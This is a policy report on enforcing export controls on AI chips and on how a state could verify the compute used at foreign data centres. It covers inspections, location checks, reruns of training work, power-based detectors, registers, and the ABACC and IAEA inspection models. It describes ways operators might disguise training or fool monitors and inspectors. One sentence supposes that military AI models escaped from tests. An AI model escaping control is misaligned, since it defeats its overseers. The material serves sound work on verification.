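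Even a careful visit shows only where the goods were that day. The owner could move the servers a week later, or fill the racks with empty cases before the officer arrives.

### Why visits in China depend on its commerce ministry

American officials can't enter a Chinese company's premises on their own authority, so BIS asks China's Ministry of Commerce to schedule the visit. The two sides agreed on procedures in April 2004, which BIS said at the time resolved a long-standing issue. For some licences, the Chinese importer must also get an End-User Statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The ministry therefore vouches for some buyers and also controls whether American officials can check them.

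Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said the ministry routinely restricted these checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). Half a day may be enough to count a few machines but not the contents of a large data centre. When asked about delays at the February 2026 hearing, David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, said he had so far seen no sign of China holding up requests for long, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable.

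### The Unverified List

BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if it can't confirm that the company is legitimate and reliable. Suppliers can still trade with the company, but they can no longer use the exceptions that let them ship some controlled goods without a licence. Before sending goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement from the company. They must also file an electronic record of every physical shipment that falls under American export rules.

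The Entity List is much harsher. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company any of the goods specified in that company's entry, and BIS now rarely grants one. BIS says it issued only 16 new licences for companies on the list in the last nine months of 2025.

In October 2022 BIS linked the two lists with deadlines. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* (2022) explains that a company would go on the milder Unverified List if BIS couldn't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it. If the host government was still preventing the check 60 days after that, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Entity List. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine that BIS had been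 able to verify.

The threat behind the deadlines seems to have had some effect. BIS soon removed another 27 organisations after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, although some of those visits might have happened anyway.

Under this policy, a company can lose access to American technology because its government won't schedule a visit, and BIS acknowledged that the circumstances may be outside the company's control. This can hurt honest companies, but it also gives them a strong reason to complain to their own government. The American threat to delist Chinese companies over audit inspections worked in a similar way.

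The threat of listing is weaker if BIS doesn't carry it out. Of the unverified checks in the Inspector General's audit, none of the 29 from 2022 and only 8 of the 65 from 2023 led to a company being put on the Unverified List. BIS didn't have to list these companies, but staff admitted that they should have nominated the company in 19 cases. In one of these, a supposed buyer in Hong Kong had no premises there and hadn't answered BIS's request. The officer had recommended listing it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover for the failure to nominate it.

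### Leaving the checks to buyers, sellers and laboratories

Eleven officers can't monitor the world's data centres, so the American government leaves much of the checking to the companies involved. The table describes four such arrangements and gives the most likely payer where the public terms don't specify one.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who pays | What the US government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
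| Approved foreign data centres | The operator, with visits by American officials | The operator for security and reports, the US government for visits | The application, regular reports, and the site during a visit |
| Chip sales to the Gulf states | The buyers, under terms agreed with Washington | Probably the buyers | The buyers' reports, on terms that are mostly unpublished |
| Renting out chips in foreign data centres | Operators check their customers, and chip suppliers check the operators | Operators and suppliers | Licence applications, and suppliers' records if it asks for them |
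| H200 sales to China | An American laboratory tests the chips, and the buyer screens its users | Probably the exporter for the test, the buyer for the screening | The laboratory's certificate, the screening procedures and a list of remote users |

BIS opened the programme for approved data centres in 2024. An operator that passes a review of its customers and security can receive chips without a separate licence for each sale. It isn't clear how much the programme has been used. BIS can also revoke approval, as it did with similar approvals for chip factories in China in September 2025.

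The Gulf sales are larger but harder to assess. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. BIS's annual report mentions "strong security conditions" for the two countries without describing them. Another government that wanted to rely on these arrangements would have to trust the US government about what they contain.

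### Testing H200 chips before they leave

Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews proposed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse them. The policy applies to chips below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth. For each chip, the total computing power an exporter ships to China can't exceed half of what it has supplied to customers in the United States.

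Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. It can test a sample, which it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time, for any reason. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of refusal still applies to chips sent to China from a third country. Chips made in Taiwan would therefore have to pass through the United States first.

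This is a fairly strong check on a narrow claim, because the laboratory can run the chip and measure it, and BIS can easily visit the laboratory. The evidence is much weaker after export. The exporter has to certify that the chips aren't for military use and pass on the buyer's account of its physical security and how it screens remote users. The exporter must also list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications, but it would need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to make visits there.

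There has been little chance to see how well this works. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that only a very small number of H200s had shipped, according to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*.

### Knowing the customer's customer

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could apparently rent them instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity didn't count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2024, BIS proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report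 large training runs, but it isn't known to have finished that rule.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800, which makes the limit equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, together they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days.

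According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission.

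BIS therefore relies on a supplier, which relies on a data centre, which relies partly on what its customers say about their owners. A shell company can deceive all three. At the July hearing, a congresswoman cited an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about 3 million AI chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A company that can fool TSMC, one of the world's most sophisticated manufacturers, could probably fool a new data centre in need of customers. A Chinese company might also try to stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres.

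### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip could help prove its location by answering a message from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

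The chip is usually much nearer than the 1,500-kilometre limit. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the distance to 1,000 kilometres. Indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its answer reduce it further. But only the 1,500-kilometre limit is certain, because someone could use a radio link that is faster than fibre.

Suppose a buyer declares that its chips are in Singapore but secretly moves them to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A server in Singapore that queried the chips would get no answer for at least 25 milliseconds, however good the connection. The owner can delay a chip's answers to make it seem farther away but can't speed them up to make it seem closer. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could be due to a busy network. A chip that doesn't answer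 may have been smuggled, or it may just be switched off or disconnected.

BIS could use these results to decide where to send its officers. If 99 percent of 100,000 chips answered quickly enough, only 1,000 would need an explanation. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer within about a millisecond to show that a chip was not in China. Somebody also has to run the servers and protect them from tampering. The method also depends on owners being unable to extract the keys from their chips, because a smuggler could otherwise copy a chip's key into another device and leave that device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

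The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be or had been tampered with. The act isn't known to have become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

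In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software that data centre operators can choose to install to monitor their chips, including where they are. It could help an honest operator demonstrate compliance, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. The reports also go to the operator first, so BIS would see them only if someone passed them on.

### What the smuggling cases show

Smuggling certainly happens. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on". The following month, prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The accusations are not yet known to have been tested at trial, but BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Assuming an eight-chip server costs $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers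 with 67,000 chips, nearly ninety times the number that now triggers the licence requirement for renting.

The case suggests that a paper trail ending in an approved country isn't enough, since the alleged scheme depended on buyers there. Neither the case nor the penalties BIS collects show how much smuggling goes undetected. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but they depend on how hard investigators work and when cases settle, and one of the largest concerned chip design software rather than chips. BIS also has a reason to emphasise the problem, because it wants more money. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026), the administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 posts. The request may well be justified, given how few officers BIS has abroad.

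Import figures are ambiguous too. A surge of chips into Malaysia could mean that smugglers were sending them on to China, or that Chinese customers were renting them in Malaysia, which seemed to be legal at the time. A location check could distinguish the two, because rented chips would still respond from Malaysia. It wouldn't have stopped Huawei from ordering chips through shell companies, because those orders didn't involve missing Nvidia chips.

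### What the chips were doing

Checks on where chips are and who uses them do not establish what the chips are used for. Even if an officer finds all 10,000 chips in the right racks, location checks place every chip in the right city, and the customer list is accurate, the chips could have spent the past three months training a model to attack computer networks, answering questions for a bank, or sitting idle. The laboratory's certificate doesn't settle this either, because it covers only how fast an H200 can run. The relying state would need evidence from inside the data centre, such as its power use, network traffic or training records.

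The H200 terms come closest to addressing how the chips are used. A buyer that rents them out needs permission to transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users. But BIS has no tool that would detect such a transfer, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or an intelligence service, or if the model turned up elsewhere.

### Objections from host states and China

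Under the November rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need American licences for advanced chips because Washington sees a high risk of diversion there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies with headquarters in the United States can avoid this requirement if their suppliers file reports. An American company's data centre in Malaysia could therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, and Malaysians might reasonably ask whether the rule protects security or American market share.

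The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS appears to be regulating a service that non-American companies provide outside the United States. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. It now maintains that rules from 2023 already prohibited the practice, so some operators could be accused of breaking them through contracts they had thought were lawful.

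Host states could reduce the need for American checks by doing more of the checking themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia shared those figures, BIS could compare them with its own export records.

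China rejects the controls altogether. Its government accuses Washington of stretching the concept of national security and applying American law outside the United States. It also sees location checks as a threat to its own security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A Chinese buyer can't easily confirm this, because nobody can inspect every circuit in such a chip. None of these arrangements lets Chinese officials inspect a data centre in the United States in return.

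These objections matter because American leverage depends on buyers choosing American chips. Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips and want them to use domestic ones. If a data centre uses only Huawei chips, BIS has no shipment to follow and no licence conditions to enforce.

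## How could a state confirm what a foreign data centre computed?

Export checks reveal little about what AI chips have computed. To confirm that, a relying state, B, needs the operator's account of the chips' work and some way to test it. Researchers have proposed compute accounting, in which B compares the computing a site could have done with what its operator has declared, and checks whether the difference is big enough to hide a violation. Some of the tools are ready, but nobody is known to have carried out the whole process at a working data centre.

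### Adding up the operations

Suppose a data centre in State A has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is roughly an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The operator declares that all of them spent 90 days training one model. Chips rarely run at their peak speed, because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Engineers call the share of the peak that goes into useful work utilisation, and this operator puts it at 40 percent. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the declared run comes to

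10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The operator has admitted that this model took about three times that amount. It is harder for B to rule out a second run that the operator hasn't mentioned.

B can count the chips and look up their peak speed, but it has to estimate their utilisation. If they actually ran at 45 percent, they finished the declared work in 80 days and could have used the remaining ten to perform another 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about twelve times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Even an error of three percentage points would leave 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP undetected.

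The operator could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP at this site in ninety days only if B's estimate were wrong by at least 13 percentage points. Over a full year, an error of slightly more than three points would be enough. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1.3 points would be enough in ninety days, so B needs a more precise estimate for a larger site. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve as an unsolved research problem.

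### Three claims and five kinds of evidence

Three of the four claims in Baker and colleagues' framework are about computing: that the declared work happened as declared, that no other large-scale work took place at the known sites, and that no large hidden sites exist. The table shows how five kinds of evidence could help a state check each of these three claims.

| Evidence | Declared work happened | Known sites did nothing else | No hidden sites | Ready today? |
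|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector on site | Collects logs and watches reruns | Counts chips and looks for unexplained machines | Visits suspect buildings | Yes, if A allows it |
| Records signed by the chips | Link a model to its code and data | Reveal other jobs, if chips can't skip a record | Little, unless chips refuse to run without approval | Limited versions, probably breakable |
| Network taps | Compare traffic with the declared job | Pick up traffic from other jobs | Nothing directly | No, still in development |
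| Power sensors | Little by themselves | Pick up power use that the declared job doesn't explain | Little | Trials on single chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff may contradict the declaration | Staff may know of other projects | Builders and suppliers may know of a site | Yes, but with unknown reliability |

### Rerunning parts of the work

B could check the first claim by repeating some of the declared work, which researchers call partial re-execution. A training run is a long series of steps that each adjust the model's weights slightly using a batch of data. With the weights from the start of a step and the same data and code, someone else can repeat the step and compare the results.

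The data centre's operator divides the training run into segments and saves a checkpoint of the model's weights at the start of each one. It also logs the data, code and settings for every segment and gives the verifying state a hash of the whole log, which lets the state detect any later change to it. After receiving the hash, the state picks some segments at random. An inspector reruns them on a trusted cluster, a smaller group of chips that both sides have secured, and checks whether each one ends with roughly the weights in the next checkpoint.

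If 2 percent of the segments are false (about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the example), 100 random checks have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.98^100). A larger lie takes fewer checks to catch. If an operator used its chips for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP and filled the gap in the log with invented segments, about a third of the log would be false, and ten random checks would have a 98 percent chance of exposing it.

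The checks need a lot of computing. If the segments are an hour long and the trusted cluster has 500 similar chips, each rerun takes about 20 hours, and 100 of them take 83 days. One-minute segments would cut this to about a day and a half, but the operator would have to save 129,600 checkpoints. At ten terabytes each, they would take up about 1.3 million terabytes.

The 87 percent figure also depends on the log being complete, because a rerun can test only work that the operator has listed. Choosing more segments would not help B find a secret job that the operator left out of the log.

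B can usually expect a rerun to match the original only approximately, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If B sets the tolerance too tight, it will accuse honest operators, but if it sets it too loose, it may accept false segments. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results it never computed, and that countering this takes additional tests.

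Finally, both sides have to trust the cluster. B would supply and guard the chips, while A would control what information left the building. B might want to use the same kind of chip as the operator, but would then have to worry that the manufacturer had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on chips B trusts. Imitating the operator's chips in software is hardly practical, since an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

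An inspector could use the same method to check an operator's claim that its data centre spent the ninety days answering customers' questions. The operator would have to keep the questions and answers so that the inspector could rerun a sample, which raises privacy problems.

Certificates signed by the chips, stating which code and data produced a given model, could replace some of the reruns. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might also stop the operator from deleting certificates or running jobs without them. Developers have already released a limited open-source version of such certificates. However, Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers can't fix some hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000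 each would cost $120 billion, so B may have to accept flawed chips for years.

### Looking for work that the operator left out

Network taps could help B find jobs that are missing from the log. Taps that captured all the traffic between chips would be the most informative, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to fit them. Taps further from the chips capture less. If the operator encrypts its traffic, B also needs a way to decrypt it inside a secure device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is schematic and nobody has yet shown that it works at a real site.

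In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that AI chips already report, such as power use, to recognise training about 98 percent of the time. Detection fell to 43 percent against the most effective disguise. The operator's own software collects these readings, so the operator could make them up or replay old ones.

An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

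Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the detector on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the other one 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect a telltale dip in power raised the lower rate to at least 98 percent.

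B can't anticipate every disguise, so it might do better to learn what permitted work looks like and investigate everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises that were new to it. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

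These results are impressive, but the test used one chip and a tiny model. At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, but B would probably have to combine readings from many chips or follow up only persistent patterns. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something unlike the declared work. The operator may have an innocent explanation, so B would first ask for one.

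The monitor is also only as good as the recordings of permitted work it is based on. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making them, the monitor may later treat training as normal and fail to flag it. Kimpson concludes that the inspector has to witness the recordings and make sure that no training takes place. One session isn't enough, since a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The inspector should also run some known training occasionally to check that the monitor flags it. That training has to resemble the declared work closely, because a faulty monitor may still catch obvious cases.

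State A may not want such sensitive probes in its data centres. Harack and colleagues warned that even 1,000 readings a second could reveal data, while Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million a second and Kimpson about 200,000. A slower meter on the whole building's power supply might be more acceptable. During large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the building's power use rises and falls with them.

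Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power data. From five minutes of data, with two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They tried eight disguises, and only extreme changes to the training schedule defeated it. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, a disguise of this kind made the operator use 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet reported such a test on a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

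### How much can a power meter rule out?

Recognising training doesn't tell B how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so B might hope to work out the number of operations from the electricity bill. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Even for ordinary 16-bit work, the energy per operation varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. B has to allow for the most expensive honest explanation of the bill. If the declared work was actually cheap, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

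hidden operations ≤ spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues applied both limits, made every assumption in the cheat's favour, and found that the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip can do simpler operations faster than the declared ones. This upper limit may be unreachable in practice, but in a test they ran, the chip did hidden work equal to 41 percent of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

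If the same 41 percent of capacity applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, it would amount to about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP over ninety days, more than the whole declared run. B therefore can't determine from a power meter alone whether the site stayed below the EU's threshold.

B could rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it really needs, but B would also have to know the chips' clock speed during the original run, which affects the energy per operation. No one has a deployable way to observe that speed, and without it the upper limit is still about 100 percent. If B knew the speed, the upper limit would fall to 5.9 percent under some further assumptions, mainly that the hidden work resembles real AI computing. For the example site this is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

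### People who would know

Building a leading model takes many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

A whistleblower programme could let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they would know if one was false. Regular meetings with B's representatives would give them a chance to report it without having to seek anyone out. B could also offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts with the log. A and B could agree on the interview topics in advance to protect trade secrets.

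If 30 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is about a 79 percent chance that at least one will. If only five people know, the chance is about 23 percent. A government that wants to deceive B will therefore involve as few people as possible, choose them carefully and watch them closely. AI may make it easier to involve fewer people, because developers will need fewer engineers as their models take over more of the work.

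These methods need no new technology, so B could start with them while engineers are still testing the devices. They also make technical cheating riskier, because to tamper with a sensor, the operator may have to involve a technician who knows nothing about the secret run but can tell something is wrong.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Even perfect checks on every known data centre would not reveal a hidden one. Satellite images can help B find suspicious buildings, but a data centre could be underground or inside an ordinary factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead, because only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would record each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is still where its owner says it is.

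B wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose there is a register of 1.5 million chips, roughly a low estimate of how many H100s Nvidia shipped in 2024, and someone has diverted 10,000 of them to a secret site. If B picks about 450 chips from the register at random and looks for them, it has a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. One missing chip could be an honest mistake, so B would then have to look at more chips from the same owner.

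The difficulty is making the register complete. Companies had sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed a register, and inspectors would have to find those chips and trace their owners. A country with its own chip factories could also leave some of its output off the register unless inspectors had access to the factories. Smuggling is another problem, and the remote location checks that American lawmakers want for exported chips would cover only new chips.

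The International Atomic Energy Agency compares nuclear plants with their design documents, partly to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same at data centres, visiting during construction to look for space or cables not accounted for in the plans. Suppliers of cooling equipment and other specialised parts may also know of sites that aren't on any list.

Chip makers could instead design chips to stop working unless they regularly receive approval. A hidden data centre would then be useless. But whoever gave the approvals could also shut down honest users, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the consent of several parties. No technology can yet stop a determined state from removing such a lock.

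### What a local inspector could do for B

A small country can't send its own staff to every data centre that concerns it, but it could hire a private firm or rely on A's authorities for much of the work. Either could count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, check seals and cameras, carry data to the trusted cluster and interview staff. Witnessing the recordings of permitted work is more sensitive, because an inspector could disable the monitor by looking away at the right moment, without leaving any sign in its later results. B should send its own inspector for that, or at least have two unconnected inspectors present.

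B can make a corrupt inspector less useful by making the random choice of segments itself. It could send the inspector the list of segments to rerun after receiving the hash of the log, so that neither the inspector nor the operator would know the choice in advance. B could also have a second team rerun a few of the same segments. This would be more conclusive than repeating a safety test, although B would still have to allow for rounding.

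Much of the evidence could travel abroad without revealing the model weights or training data:

- the number of chips and their serial numbers;
- hashes of the log, the code, the data and the checkpoints;
- which segments the inspector reran, and whether each one matched within the agreed tolerance;
- electricity totals for each hour or day;
- the times of any alarms, and how the inspector resolved them.

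The checkpoints, training data, code, recorded traffic and fast power readings should stay in A or in the trusted cluster. A competitor could still use the electricity totals and the length of the log, from the list above, to estimate the size of a training run. A might accept this risk for commercial models but not for military ones.

If B gets only this evidence, it has to rely on the inspector's word that the hashes came from the real files and that the reruns took place. Signatures from devices B trusts would help, provided nobody in A has tampered with the devices.

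### Spreading, disguising and shrinking the work

An operator can divide a training run among several data centres that each look too small to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. Some of these sites could be in countries that haven't joined any agreement.

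One countermeasure is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. If the model has 100 billion weights and each update takes two bytes, each exchange involves 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte a second. The same connection could carry about 250,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, so the chips could still answer customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. Inspectors could probably enforce this with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. But researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works today may be too high in a few years.

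An operator can also describe a training run as something else, such as a weather simulation. Reruns and power sensors might expose this, but B can first check whether the declared work is plausible. For example, B would have reason to question a leading AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on weather forecasts. Other cases are less clear, because a developer may have good reasons to mix training, testing and customer requests on the same chips. The inspector needs more recordings as the declared work becomes more varied, and nobody has measured how this burden grows.

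Better algorithms gradually undermine any fixed threshold. If they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. An error of less than two percentage points in utilisation would then be enough to hide it at the example site. B could press for a lower threshold, but inspectors would have to cover more sites and measure each one more precisely. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification can show governments what the newest models can do, in time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

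## Who should do the checking when the states are rivals?

Somebody has to count the chips, guard the trusted cluster and witness the recordings of permitted work. If A and B are allies, B may accept an inspector who works for A. The United States and China would find this much harder, since each would suspect the other of cheating and of using inspections to steal secrets.

Harack and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect verification but don't say which is better. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines the activity itself. In indirect verification, it relies on an intermediary, usually the host state's own regulator, and judges how well the intermediary does its job. The inspecting side will usually prefer direct verification because it gets more reliable information, while the inspected side will usually prefer indirect verification because it can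 keep more of its secrets.

The table compares four possible arrangements for checking AI. The first three have working examples in nuclear or chemical inspection, and the fourth is based on practices in aviation, shipping and finance.

| Arrangement | Who enters the data centre | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals inspect each other | People from the other side | Both may overlook something that matters to a third country |
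| A regional body inspects, and an international body checks part of its work | Regional inspectors, and sometimes international ones | The international body may rely too heavily on the regional one |
| An international inspectorate | The inspectorate's own staff | A powerful state may refuse to let them in |
| An international body certifies each state's regulator | The host state's regulator | The host state may lie |

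### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

By the late 1980s, Brazil and Argentina had each secretly learned to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. In 1991 the regional rivals agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both kept the promise. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones.

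Neither Argentina nor Brazil alone can control ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. Each country appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and supplies six of the twelve members of its secretariat, and an Argentine and a Brazilian head the agency in alternate years. The inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) argues that their industry experience makes them more effective inspectors.

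In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to compare sites with their design documents. Its inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and applied 1,265 seals. The agency found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025.

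ABACC called up 55 of its 100 inspectors in 2024. The 28 Argentines spent an average of about 14 days each on inspections, and the 27 Brazilians about six. States in an AI agreement could likewise borrow engineers for a couple of weeks a year, which would be easier than persuading them to leave their jobs. But a Chinese engineer who had spent two weeks inside an American developer's data centre would then go home to work for a competitor. Inspectors from universities or government laboratories would have less commercial use for what they saw, though their governments might still ask them about it.

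Mutual inspection also works best when both sides have something to inspect. At the end of 2024, ABACC was responsible for 50 facilities in Argentina and 25 in Brazil. The United States and China both have leading AI developers, so each could give the other access to its developers in return for the same. Kenya has no leading AI developers, so it couldn't offer either country such an exchange.

If rival states checked each other, other countries would benefit too, because each rival would have a strong reason to expose the other's violations. But the rivals could also both have reason to keep quiet. If American and Chinese military models had both escaped from tests, the two governments might prefer not to tell anyone else. Other countries would therefore want an outsider to check as well.

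### Why the IAEA takes its own measurements

The IAEA provides that outside check on Brazil and Argentina. The two countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in December 1991, and it took effect in 1994. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) requires the IAEA to avoid unnecessary duplication and take account of how effective the joint system is, but also to verify that system's findings with its own measurements and observations.

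ABACC does most of the bookkeeping. It collects reports based on the plant operators' records and keeps central accounts of the nuclear material in both countries. It tells the IAEA every month what has changed and sends it ABACC's inspection reports. The two agencies plan their visits together, and when both need samples, they take them at the same time from the same randomly chosen items. If their laboratories get different results, the reason can't be that they tested different items.

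The IAEA takes ABACC's inspections into account when it decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect a site. The two agencies agree on estimates of the inspection effort each site needs, but these apply only if ABACC keeps sending its reports and doing its share of the inspections. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has stopped, a joint committee must meet as soon as possible and can propose new estimates. The committee also meets at least once a year, most recently on 3 November 2026.

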